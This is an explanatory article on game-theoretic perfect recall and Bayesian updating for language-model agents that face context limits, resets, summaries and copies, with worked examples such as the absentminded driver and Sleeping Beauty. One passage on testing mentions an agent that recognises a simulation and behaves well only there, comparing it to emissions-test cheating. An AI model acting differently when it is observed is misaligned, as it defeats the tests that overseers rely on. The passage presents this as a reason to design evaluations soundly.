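# Perfect recall and Bayesian updating in AI agents with memory limits and resets

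## What do perfect recall and Bayesian updating mean?

Perfect recall is the game-theoretic assumption that, at every decision, a player can reconstruct all its own earlier observations and actions in order. Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs when evidence arrives. It determines how much a probability should change, based on how likely the evidence was under each possibility considered. Theories of games that unfold over time usually assume both. Perfect recall supports Bayesian updating because a player who revises its beliefs step by step needs the results of the earlier steps.

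Perfect recall is hard to assume for AI agents, and forgetting can also interfere with Bayesian updating. A program built around a language model reads a limited amount of text at a time. Its operators restart it, replace long records with summaries, and swap in newly trained versions. Whether game theory's results still apply to such an agent depends on the exact conditions a player must meet.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall in 1953, and researchers still disagree about whom it describes. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats it as a natural assumption for people, who cannot choose what to forget, but perhaps a needlessly restrictive one for software. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view. People do forget, but nobody can predict what or when, so human forgetting is hard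 to model faithfully, whereas an engineer can specify exactly what an AI agent forgets.

### Game trees and information sets

A game tree represents every way a game could go. Each node is a situation, and each branch leading out of it is an action open to whoever moves there, which may be a player or chance. Each end point has a payoff for each player. Players often do not know which node they have reached. An information set represents this uncertainty by grouping the nodes that a player cannot tell apart when it moves. All the nodes in a set must offer the same actions, since the player could otherwise use the available actions to tell them apart.

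A small game serves as an example throughout. An agent meets an opponent for a series of rounds, and in each round, each player either cooperates or defects. Before the first round, chance picks one of two types for the opponent with equal probability. A reliable opponent cooperates in each round with probability 0.9, and a coin-flipper with probability 0.5. Either type's move in each round is independent of everything that came before. The agent never sees the opponent's type, only its move after each round.

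The game tree first branches on the opponent's type, so every later situation appears twice, once for each type. Each round has two moves and four possible outcomes, so ten rounds allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different records of play. An agent that remembers the whole record has one information set for each possible record. Each set contains exactly two nodes, one where the opponent is reliable and one where the opponent is a coin-flipper.

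A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single node, as in chess, where both players see the whole position. The agent here cannot have perfect information, however good its memory, because no observation reveals the type with certainty.

### Perfect recall

A player's personal history at a node is the ordered list of information sets it has passed through to get there and the action it chose at each. Berker and colleagues define perfect recall as requiring any two nodes in the same information set to have the same personal history. This history reflects the player's past observations because they determine which information sets it was in. If two different personal histories lead to the same information set, the player has forgotten whatever distinguished them.

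The agent with the full record has perfect recall. The two nodes in its information set differ only in the opponent's type, which it never knew. Suppose instead that the agent can see the opponent's ten moves but not its own. Then 1,024 different sequences of its own moves lead to the same information set, so perfect recall fails. The agent still knows exactly as much about the opponent's type, because the opponent's behaviour does not depend on the agent's. Whether a failure of perfect recall damages a particular belief therefore depends on what information is missing.

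Schlegel and Sun, following a result by Klaus Ritzberger, split perfect recall into three independent conditions: a player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. The agent that doesn't remember its own moves violates only the first. The third fails under absentmindedness, a kind of imperfect recall where a player cannot tell whether it has already been at the same decision. In the game tree, this means a single path passes through one information set more than once. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many moves have been made, which rules out absentmindedness but still allows ordinary forgetting.

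The value of memory differs from the value of information, and confusing the two makes it easy to overrate memory. A one-player game in Berker and colleagues shows the difference. The player cannot see the outcome of a chance move and also forgets things it once knew, and its best strategy earns 2/3 on average. If the player remembers everything it once knew but learns nothing new, the average rises to 3/2. If it also sees the outcome of the chance move, the average rises to 2. The full increase from 2/3 to 2 therefore comes partly from recall and partly from new information.

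### Two ways to randomise

A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one action for every information set the player might reach. *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, distinguishes two ways for players to randomise. In a mixed strategy, the player draws one complete plan at random before play begins, while in a behaviour strategy the player makes a separate random choice at each information set.

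Suppose an agent moves twice and wants to cooperate both times or defect both times, with equal probability. A mixed strategy does this with one coin toss at the start. A behaviour strategy can do it too if the agent remembers its first move, because the agent can toss a coin at the first decision and repeat that move at the second. Without that memory, the second decision is a single information set, so a behaviour strategy gives it one probability of cooperating, whatever the first move was. Two independent fair tosses then produce mismatched moves half of the time.

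The mixed strategy still works, but only because the plan drawn at the start preserves the result of the first toss until the second move. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) sets mixed strategies aside for forgetful agents because they imply a form of memory that these agents are supposed to lack. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can achieve the same results with either kind of strategy.

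### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence e:

P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e)

For two rival hypotheses, it is simpler to work with odds, the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

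In the running example, the two types are equally likely at the start, so the odds that the opponent is the reliable type begin at 1. Each cooperation multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each defection multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the opponent cooperates in eight of ten rounds, the odds become 1.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 4.4, which is a probability of 4.4/5.4, or about 0.82. The agent assigns this probability to the reliable-type node, one of the two nodes in its information set.

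A single defection undoes the effect of nearly three cooperations, so the belief can rise and fall on its way to 0.82. If the defections come in rounds three and eight, the belief rises to 0.76 after two rounds, falls to 0.39 after the third, recovers to 0.87 by the seventh, falls to 0.58 after the eighth and ends at 0.82. The same ten moves in any other order would also produce a final belief of 0.82.

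### Why the updates can be chained

The agent could get the odds after round ten by multiplying the odds after round nine once, instead of starting again from the first round. Perfect recall justifies this shortcut. When the agent forgets nothing, each new information set refines the last one, which means it rules out some of the continuations that were possible a round earlier and never readmits one that was already excluded.

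Under Bayesian updating, an agent's current belief equals the average of its possible next beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. For example, at an unrounded belief of 0.815, the agent expects cooperation in the next round with probability 0.815 × 0.9 + 0.185 × 0.5 = 0.826. Cooperation would raise its belief to 0.888, and defection would lower it to 0.469. The weighted average is 0.826 × 0.888 + 0.174 × 0.469 = 0.815, the same as its current belief.

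On average, the agent's updated belief that the opponent is reliable equals its current belief. Multiplying the probability of an observation by the agent's belief in the reliable type after it gives the probability that the opponent is reliable and the observation occurs. Adding these products over all possible observations gives the current probability that the opponent is reliable. If the agent could foresee that its belief would rise on average, it would have grounds to raise it now.

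The average uses the agent's own probabilities. Someone who knew that the opponent was reliable would expect the agent's belief to rise, to 0.846 on average after one more round, even if the agent updated correctly. An agent that ignored all evidence and stayed at 0.5 forever would also satisfy the property, so satisfying it doesn't show that an agent reasons well.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a test of Bayesian updating. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. For a Bayesian whose prior matches the true chances, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. In one of their examples, a person starts at 1/2 and receives two signals, each correct three times in four. She ends at 9/10 or 1/10 if the signals agree and back at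 1/2 if they conflict. Her average belief stays at 1/2, and movement and uncertainty reduction both average 1/10. Someone who keeps changing her mind without growing more certain is probably not updating by Bayes' rule. An observer can conclude this without knowing what evidence she saw, so researchers can apply the same kind of test to language models.

### An agent that expects to forget

A language-model agent can retain information in the model's weights, its context window and external storage. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model itself as a function from tokens (words or pieces of words) to tokens, with no persistent state. The model can therefore use information about the present interaction only if that information is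 in the context window, the text it can read when it produces its next output. Notes and logs can be kept outside the model in files or databases, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats such storage as a way to take over work that the context window does badly. A surrounding program, often called the harness, decides what goes into the window. It has to fit standing instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved notes and the growing history into a fixed length, with space left for the answer. A note on disk therefore adds to the agent's recall at a given decision only if the harness puts the note, or a way to fetch it, in the context window.

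A reset starts a new run with none of the earlier record in the context window. Suppose the agent in the running example has reached a belief of 0.815 and knows that a reset will come before its next decision, with no notes carried over. After the reset it will have the original set-up and no observations, so its belief will be 0.5. The agent can predict this fall of 0.315 with certainty, which violates the martingale property. Even a one-in-five chance of a reset violates it, because the expected next belief is then 0.8 × 0.815 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.752 rather than 0.815. On Augenblick and Rabin's measures, the certain reset produces movement of 0.099 while uncertainty rises by the same amount, from 0.151 to 0.25.

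Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection implies that an agent should lower its belief now if it expects the belief to be lower later. The principle requires a person's present credence (degree of belief) to equal her expected future credence. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses a counterexample by William Talbott. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one time in ten. Reflection would wrongly require you to believe now that the chance you are having spaghetti is 10%, even though the plate is in front of you.

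Briggs restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that the evidence they update on will be true. For other agents, Briggs subtracts from the future credence the amount by which the agent expects it to depart from what its evidence supports. For the agent facing a reset, the future credence is 0.5 and the expected departure is 0.5 − 0.815 = −0.315, so the subtraction gives 0.815, the agent's current credence. The agent should keep that credence, because the coming reset is no evidence about the opponent.

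The resets can still cost the agent money. At 0.815 the agent would pay 81 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the opponent is reliable, and after the reset it would sell the same ticket for 50. A trader who knew the schedule of resets could collect 31 cents each time without knowing anything about the opponent. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book, and by the usual argument, exposure to one proves that an agent's beliefs are incoherent. Briggs disputes that inference for Reflection, arguing that the bets exploit self-doubt, an agent's suspicion that its own beliefs are or will be defective, and that an agent with good reason for the suspicion is not incoherent. This seems right for the resetting agent, although the trader can still collect the 31 cents.

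The restarted agent's belief of 0.5 isn't a mistake either, because it has no other evidence. If it watches one more round, its belief will rise to 0.643 after a cooperation or fall to 0.167 after a defection. It expects cooperation with probability 0.7, so the weighted average of these two beliefs is 0.5, which satisfies the martingale property. Its predecessor expected cooperation with probability 0.826 and would have calculated that average as 0.56. Each run is Bayesian from its own starting point, and the property fails only across the restart.

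## How do context limits, resets, summaries and retraining look in a game model?

In a game tree, rounds dropped from the context, resets, summaries and failed searches through stored notes all put nodes that the agent could once tell apart into the same information set. Retraining the model instead changes how the agent acts on what it reads.

### What a game delivers and what a player keeps

An information set shows which nodes a player cannot tell apart, but not whether the player never received the information that separates them or received it and lost it. In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2022) give the example of Alice, who has left home and no longer knows whether she locked the door. The nodes "locked" and "not locked" share an information set only because of Alice's poor memory, but the game tree presents this as if it were a rule of the game.

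Battigalli and Generoso propose describing a game's rules separately from its players' memory. The rules specify a flow of information. During play, players receive messages that depend on the moves so far and list the available actions. A player's personal history is the sequence of messages it has received and actions it has taken. The description of memory gives, for each personal history, all the histories the player cannot rule out from what it remembers. With perfect memory, only the actual history remains. The flow and the memory together determine the stock of information the player has when it moves, and information sets represent only this stock. Every possible system of information sets, including those with absentmindedness, results from some combination of flow and memory, and often from several.

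The framework requires a player to retain at least the latest message, which for a language model is whatever the harness has put in the context window. If the player is the model alone, the harness is part of the game's rules, and a shortened window means that the game delivers less information. If the player is the whole system, including the harness, a shortened window is a failure of memory. The information sets are the same either way, so the choice doesn't affect the analysis of an agent that nobody intends to change. It does matter when estimating the value of a better harness, because a harness can only preserve information that the game has delivered.

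### The information sets of a three-round game

Suppose the running example lasts three rounds, and the agent can read the current round number and the previous round's moves, but no earlier moves. In the drawing below, each pair of letters shows one round's moves, the agent's first, and each pair of brackets encloses one information set.

```
Round 1   [ start ]

Round 2   [ CC ]   [ CD ]   [ DC ]   [ DD ]

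Round 3   [ CC-CC   CD-CC   DC-CC   DD-CC ]
          [ CC-CD   CD-CD   DC-CD   DD-CD ]
          [ CC-DC   CD-DC   DC-DC   DD-DC ]
          [ CC-DD   CD-DD   DC-DD   DD-DD ]
```

Every entry stands for two nodes, one for each type of opponent. In round two the agent still has perfect recall, since the previous round is the whole record. In round three, each information set groups histories with four different first rounds, and the agent no longer knows its own first move or the opponent's. If the agent kept the full record, every entry would have its own brackets.

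The same 42 decision nodes fall into very different groups depending on what the agent can read:

| What the agent can read | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Information sets in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 1 set of 2 nodes | 4 sets of 2 | 16 sets of 2 | 21 |
| Previous round and round number | 1 set of 2 | 4 sets of 2 | 4 sets of 8 | 9 |
| Previous round, no round number | 1 set of 2 | 4 sets of 10, shared with round 3 | Shared with round 2 | 5 |
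| Round number only | 1 set of 2 | 1 set of 8 | 1 set of 32 | 3 |
| Nothing | 1 set of 42, shared by all rounds | Shared | Shared | 1 |

Removing the round number turns ordinary forgetting into absentmindedness, where an agent cannot tell apart two decisions on the same path through the game. If both players cooperate in rounds one and two, the agent reads "we both cooperated" before round two and again before round three, and without a number it cannot tell which round it is in.

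The shorter window also changes what the agent believes. Suppose the opponent defects in round one and cooperates in round two, and the agent's own moves don't depend on what it sees. With the full record, the odds that the opponent is reliable are 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36, a probability of 0.26. With only the previous round, the odds are 1.8, a probability of 0.64. The second belief is still calibrated, because it is the average of the beliefs the agent would hold if it remembered a first-round cooperation (0.76) or a first-round defection (0.26), weighted by how likely each is given the cooperation in round two.

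A complete log restores perfect recall. If the harness shows the agent both earlier rounds before round three, the sixteen entries separate again. Battigalli and Generoso call feedback cumulative when each new message also conveys everything the player has seen and done before. They prove that under cumulative feedback, a player who remembers only the latest message has the same information sets as one with perfect memory. They give the example of chess, where amateurs who don't write down their moves must rely on memory, while a tournament or an online platform keeps a log that both players can consult.

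The log has to include the agent's own actions as well as the opponent's, and the agent has to be able to use it. Battigalli and Generoso acknowledge that their proof replaces an assumption about memory with an assumption that players can fully process a possibly complex message. This is a substantial assumption for a language model with a very long log in its context window.

### Which mechanism breaks which part of perfect recall

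Ritzberger's three conditions for perfect recall, which Schlegel and Sun state formally, help identify which part of perfect recall each mechanism undermines. A player remembers what it knew if every course of play it could once rule out stays ruled out. It remembers what it did if learning its own past choices would not divide any of its information sets further. Time has an unambiguous order if no information set can come before itself, directly or by way of others. Schlegel and Sun give the example of sending transactions to a blockchain's waiting pool, where the order is unclear because the sender doesn't know how others will order them.

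| Mechanism | Counterpart in the model | What the agent did | What the agent knew | Order of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated window | Bounded recall: strategies depend only on the last few rounds | Lost beyond the window | Lost beyond the window | Kept if rounds have numbers |
| Reset without a clock | Absentmindedness: decisions in different runs share an information set | Lost | Lost | Lost |
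| Compaction | A message from an earlier self | Lost where the summary omits it | Lost where the summary omits it | Kept if the summary includes it |
| Retrieval from notes | Recall that may fail, represented by a chance move | Lost when the search fails | Lost when the search fails | Kept if notes have dates |
| Parallel copies | A team that cannot talk | No copy knows the others' actions | No copy knows the others' observations | Unclear if copies run at once |
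| Policy update | A change in the strategy itself | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |

The loss of order is harder to repair than the other losses. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, distinguish players who forget only their own actions from players who also forget signals they received. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) showed that any game without absentmindedness has an equivalent version in which the player forgets only its own actions, though that version may be exponentially larger. The line between lost actions and lost signals therefore depends partly on how the game is drawn. The result does not extend to absentmindedness, which gives operators a reason to put a date or a run number in the prompt even when nothing else survives a reset.

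In **compaction**, writing the summary is an action by an earlier self, and the later self sees only the summary. After compaction, an information set contains every record that would have produced the same summary. If the summary of two rounds is "the opponent cooperated once", the agent no longer knows in which round. Battigalli and Generoso use the term "statistical memory" for remembering how often each thing happened but not in what order. Forgetting the order does the agent no harm in the running example, where order doesn't matter, but it might against other opponents.

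Summaries can also be false. Suppose the opponent defected once but the summary reports two cooperations. An agent that knows its summaries contain errors can treat the report as a noisy signal and keep the true record among the possibilities it considers. If it instead assumes the report is correct, it rules out what actually happened. Battigalli and Generoso call this information distortion and point out that information sets cannot represent it, since the true node always belongs to the information set the player has reached. Bayes' rule cannot correct the error either, because updating never raises a probability of zero.

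**Retrieval.** Battigalli and Generoso model how players store information and leave retrieval to later work, but they note that chance moves could make memory random. Suppose that before round three the agent searches for its note on round one, and a chance move determines whether the search succeeds. Round three then has 64 nodes instead of 32. The 32 nodes where the agent finds the note form sixteen information sets of two nodes each, and the other 32 form four sets of eight.

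An agent that searches its memory by similarity might confuse a record of ten cooperations with one of eleven, and eleven with twelve, but never ten with twelve. Information sets cannot represent this pattern, because ten and eleven would have to share a set, and so would eleven and twelve, which would put ten and twelve in the same set.

**Parallel copies.** The 2025 paper by Gimbert and co-authors includes a game that shows how a team can be modeled as a single forgetful player. Someone rolls a die with outcomes 0, 1 and 2. Alice and then Bob each choose a side of a coin. They win if the sides match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. In the simplest version, neither sees the roll or the other's choice, and their best plan is always to match, which wins two times in three. When the game is modeled with one player making both choices, Bob's ignorance of Alice's choice becomes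 that player's failure to remember its own earlier move. Alice and Bob could also be two copies of one model working on the same task without contact.

A strategy is a function from information sets to actions, and retraining replaces that function. After a reset, the agent applies the same function to less information, whereas after retraining it may act differently on exactly the same text. A game tree has no natural place for retraining, because it shows moves but not the rules that produce them. Whether retraining changes an agent's beliefs in the way evidence should is a separate question.

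### When forgetting does no strategic harm

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses a representation that shows decision rules explicitly. An influence diagram draws a game as a network of chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable when it decides. The paper adds a node for each decision rule, which gives the probabilities of the agent's actions for everything it might see. An absentminded agent has one rule node attached to several decisions, and each decision is an independent draw from that rule. An agent that has merely forgotten something has a separate rule for each decision. The notation could also show a policy update by giving decisions after the update a new rule node, even where the agent reads the same text as before.

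These diagrams can be used to define sufficient recall, a weaker condition than perfect recall. An arrow runs from rule A to rule B when changing A can change which B is best. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rules never form a loop. It can then choose its rules one at a time without revising earlier ones. When every agent has sufficient recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A computer can check the condition in time polynomial in the diagram's size. The definition assumes that no two decisions share a rule, so it doesn't cover absentminded agents.

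In the three-round example, suppose the agent sees only the opponent's previous move, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each round. The agent lacks perfect recall. But the opponent ignores the agent's moves, so the agent's rule for one round doesn't affect which rule is best in another. There are therefore no arrows between the agent's rules, and the agent has sufficient recall.

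The condition fails if the agent can also see its own previous move. It could then use that move as a note to itself, cooperating in round two only if the opponent cooperated in round one. If it sees before round three that it defected in round two, it can infer that the opponent defected in round one. Its belief after a second-round cooperation is then 0.26 instead of 0.64, although the text in its window is the same as before. The best way to read the note depends on the rule for round two, and whether the note is worth writing depends on the rule for round three, so the agent has to choose the two rules together. The extra information still cannot make its best plan worse.

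An opponent that responds to the agent's moves can also create a loop. If the opponent copies the agent's last move and the agent has forgotten it, the agent can predict the opponent only by working out which move it probably made under its own rule.

Loops can prevent an equilibrium, though they don't always. In an example from Fox and colleagues, Bob plays matching pennies against Alice, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, and he loses automatically if the two disagree. By then he has forgotten what he submitted. If he always plays the same side, Alice can exploit him. If he randomises separately at each decision, he often contradicts himself and would do better to always play one side. No pair of behaviour strategies is therefore an equilibrium. A mixed strategy solves the problem, but only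 by giving Bob the kind of memory he is supposed to lack.

### One player, a team or a machine

Anyone who models a forgetful agent also has to decide who the players are. One option is a single player with imperfect recall, whose plan covers every information set and maximises the expected payoff from the start of the game. This suits a developer who chooses one policy for all runs of an agent. It assumes that someone can coordinate the whole plan in advance, and the best plan can be very hard to find. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that solving a one-player game takes polynomial time with perfect recall but is NP-hard with imperfect recall. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

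A second option treats each information set, or each run, as a separate self, and gives all the selves the same payoff. Each self controls only its own action and takes the others' behaviour as given. This team model suits runs that reason for themselves about what to do. The best plan for a single player is also an equilibrium among the selves, but the selves can settle on a worse equilibrium. Suppose two selves earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each expects B from the other, neither gains by switching alone, so they earn 1, even though a single player choosing the whole plan would pick A twice. If a policy update changes what the agent pursues, the selves no longer share a payoff. The new version then needs its own payoffs, and the old and new versions may even be opponents.

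The remaining option is to set aside the agent's point of view and model the agent as a fixed automaton, a rule that turns the text in the window into probabilities of actions. The two types of opponent in the running example are automata of the simplest kind. An outsider can predict the agent from the rule and the contents of the window, without knowing what the agent believes or whether it has perfect recall. However, the model doesn't cover what the agent should do, and it holds only while the weights and the harness stay the same.

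Optimisation can still produce an automaton. Fox and colleagues observe that in Markov games, where play moves between states over time, agents often have to learn one rule that depends only on the current state. Such an agent is absentminded by design because it applies the same rule at every step. It makes sense to treat the agent as a player during training, but once its rule is fixed, an outsider can treat it as an automaton.

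### Do AI agents really forget?

Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer argue in two co-authored papers that designers often have reasons to make AI agents forget, or to build them in a way that amounts to forgetting (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues; Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Imperfect-Recall Games*). Computer memory is plentiful and reliable, so a designer could give an agent perfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that perfect recall looks like a natural assumption and that most standard AI models make it.

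Privacy is the plainest reason to build an agent that forgets. Conitzer's example is a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it may not store information about that person. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* adds a medical system that looks for blood donors. People would trust it with their health records only if it deleted what it learned about unsuitable candidates. The paper also gives testing as a reason. Developers run agents in simulations to predict their real-world behaviour, but an agent that can recognise the simulation may behave well only in the simulation, as Volkswagen's software did when it detected emissions tests. The test therefore works only if the agent cannot remember whether it has already acted in a simulation.

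In these cases the agent itself loses information. The argument from poker is less direct. Programs that beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em computed their strategies from simplified versions of the game, which left out unimportant details of the past to make room for a finer description of the present. The programs could still keep a full record of each hand. But a harness faces a similar trade-off whenever old rounds and current material compete for space in the context window.

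Copies are the most debatable case. Two copies running on different machines never had each other's information, so they have forgotten something only if an analyst has already counted them as one agent. The 2023 paper defends that choice with the example of a recommendation system installed on many phones that have no contact for a day. The system is meant to learn which content people like, and showing everyone the same item would reveal little, so each phone should choose at random. A single agent with perfect recall never strictly needs to randomise when it has no opponent, so the whole system cannot be modelled as such an agent. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that the phones are one forgetful player, because a team of copies that must all follow the same rule would need to randomise for the same reason.

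Like Berker and colleagues, both papers hold that designed forgetting is predictable. That is true of a fixed context window or a deletion policy, but much less clear for a summary written by a language model or a search that ranks notes by similarity, where even the designer may not know in advance what will be missing.

The argument that an AI agent has reliable memory is strongest for short interactions. A complete log of ten rounds fits easily into a context window, and an agent that reads the log correctly has perfect recall. Over a long deployment, the log can outgrow the window, and storing it on disk doesn't by itself give the agent perfect recall.

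## What should an agent believe and plan when it cannot remember its own past?

If an agent has perfect recall, the best plan it can make in advance remains the best at every point it expects to reach. An agent without perfect recall can follow the best plan, learn nothing unexpected, and still calculate that it should switch to a worse one. Whether it makes this mistake depends on how it forms beliefs after forgetting and whether it assumes that its present choice also determines its choices at other times.

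### Kuhn's theorem and how it fails

Kuhn's theorem is that, in a finite game, a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy that leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged, whatever the other players do. The player can also replace any behaviour strategy with a mixed strategy in the same way.

At each information set, the behaviour strategy is based only on the complete plans that could lead the player there, weighted by their probabilities in the mixed strategy. The player takes each action with a probability equal to the weighted share of those plans that prescribe it. This works because all the nodes in the set have the same personal history, so the same plans lead to all of them. If the player has forgotten something, different plans may lead to different nodes in the set. The shares can then differ between nodes, so a single probability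 for each action may not match them all.

A small game shows the loss. An agent chooses L or R, forgets its choice, and chooses again. An opponent who sees neither choice guesses L or R. The agent wins 1 if its two choices match each other and differ from the guess, and 0 otherwise.

With a mixed strategy, the agent tosses a fair coin before play to decide between "L both times" and "R both times". Its choices always match and the opponent's guess is wrong half the time, so the agent wins 1/2 on average against any opponent. It cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses at random will be right half the time.

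With a behaviour strategy, the agent chooses L with probability p the first time and q the second time. It wins with probability pq if the guess is R, and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the guess is L. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so at least one of the two probabilities is 1/4 or less. The agent therefore cannot guarantee a winning probability above 1/4, but it can guarantee 1/4 by tossing a fair coin each time.

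A stored random seed removes the gap. The harness draws one random bit before the first choice and puts it in the context window at both decisions. The agent chooses L if the bit is 0 and R if it is 1, so its choices match again and it wins half the time. The seed must stay secret, because an opponent who could read it would win every time. Random sampling of a language model's output doesn't provide this benefit alone, because each run makes fresh draws.

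### The absentminded driver

Absentmindedness breaks the other half of Kuhn's theorem. The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) uses a version in which the payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both.

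The driver has only two pure strategies. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, so no mixture of the two can pay more than 1. But if he continues with probability x at each exit, his expected payoff is

u(x) = x² × 1 + x(1 − x) × 4 = 4x − 3x²

This is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps the driver, even though he has no opponent, because the behaviour strategy sometimes has him continue once and then exit, which neither pure strategy can do. Zheng and colleagues show that without absentmindedness, the payoff of a player acting alone is linear in the probabilities at any one information set, so some deterministic plan is always among the best and the player never needs to randomise.

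Now suppose the driver has set out with x = 2/3 and reaches an exit. Every trip includes the first exit, and two-thirds of trips include the second, so three out of every five exits he comes to are first exits. If he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first, he might reconsider his whole plan. A new probability y of continuing would be worth

3/5 × (4y − 3y²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3y) = 8/5 + (6/5)y − (9/5)y²

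This is highest at y = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at his original 2/3, so he seems to have a reason to switch. Yet a driver who sets out with 1/3 earns only 1 on average, while one who sets out with 2/3 earns 4/3. The driver has also learned nothing on the road, since he knew all along that he would reach an exit.

Part of the problem is that the belief of 3/5 was correct only for a driver who continues with probability 2/3. But letting the belief change with y doesn't fix the calculation, which then gives about 0.53. The more basic mistake is double counting. The belief already gives extra weight to trips that reach both exits, because they contain two decisions, and the calculation then counts the effect of changing both decisions at each one.

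The paradox disappears if the driver considers changing only his present action and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now yields 4 if he is at the second exit, which has probability 2/5, so exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and if he continues from the second he gets 1, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

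### Two rules for beliefs after a reset

The driver's belief of 3/5 came from counting visits to exits, which is a disputed way of forming beliefs. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

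"Thirders" answer 1/3 because, if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of all awakenings would follow heads. "Halvers" answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up whichever way the coin landed, so they argue that waking gives her no evidence about it.

Tewolde and colleagues give general versions of both rules, which go back to Piccione and Rubinstein:

- **Generalised thirding:** the probability of being at a node is the probability of reaching that node, divided by the expected number of visits to its information set.
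- **Generalised double halving:** the probability of being on a complete path through the game is the probability of that path, divided by the probability of reaching the information set at least once. Paths that never reach the set get zero.

For the driver, thirding divides 1 by 5/3 visits, which gives the 3/5 used above.

An agent restarted without a record is in Beauty's position if it cannot tell how many times it has run before. In the running example, its belief that the opponent was reliable returned to 0.5 after a reset. Thirding and double halving both give that figure as long as the number of runs doesn't depend on the opponent's type. Suppose instead that a reliable opponent leads to one run and a coin-flipper to three, perhaps because defections cause failures and the operator restarts the agent after each failure. When the agent wakes up with no record, its probability that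 the opponent is reliable should then be 1/4 under thirding and 1/2 under double halving.

Thirding also fits Bayes' rule better than double halving does. Suppose Beauty wakes up and then learns that this is her first awakening. A thirder initially gives probability 1/3 to each of the three possible awakenings. The news rules out the second tails awakening, which raises heads to 1/2, as Bayes' rule requires. A double halver initially gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each tails awakening, so Bayes' rule would raise heads to 2/3. But the double-halving formula still gives 1/2 after the news (hence "double"), because the first awakening happens whichever way the coin lands. This difference counts in favour of thirding for an agent that is supposed to update by Bayes' rule within each run.

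### Bets against Sleeping Beauty

To get from a belief to a decision, the agent must also decide what its choice will affect. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what the choice causes. Choosing differently now doesn't change what it does at other visits to the same information set, so it treats its behaviour there as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its choice as evidence about what it does elsewhere, so if it chooses differently now, it should expect to make that same choice at every visit to the set.

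Suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty the same bet every time she wakes. She loses 10 at each awakening if the coin landed tails, and wins a fixed amount if it landed heads. On Sunday she can see that accepting every time would cost her 20 after tails, so she should require at least 20 for heads. The four combinations of beliefs and decision theories give different minimum prices when she wakes:

| Belief rule | Decision theory | Chance of heads | Tails loss she counts | Minimum win on heads |
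|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | Causal | 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| Thirding | Causal | 1/3 | 10 | 20 |
| Halving | Evidential | 1/2 | 20 | 20 |
| Thirding | Evidential | 1/3 | 20 | 40 |

Only the causal thirder and the evidential halver match the price from Sunday. A causal halver ignores the second bet, while an evidential thirder counts it twice. The driver made the same double-counting mistake when he reconsidered his whole plan.

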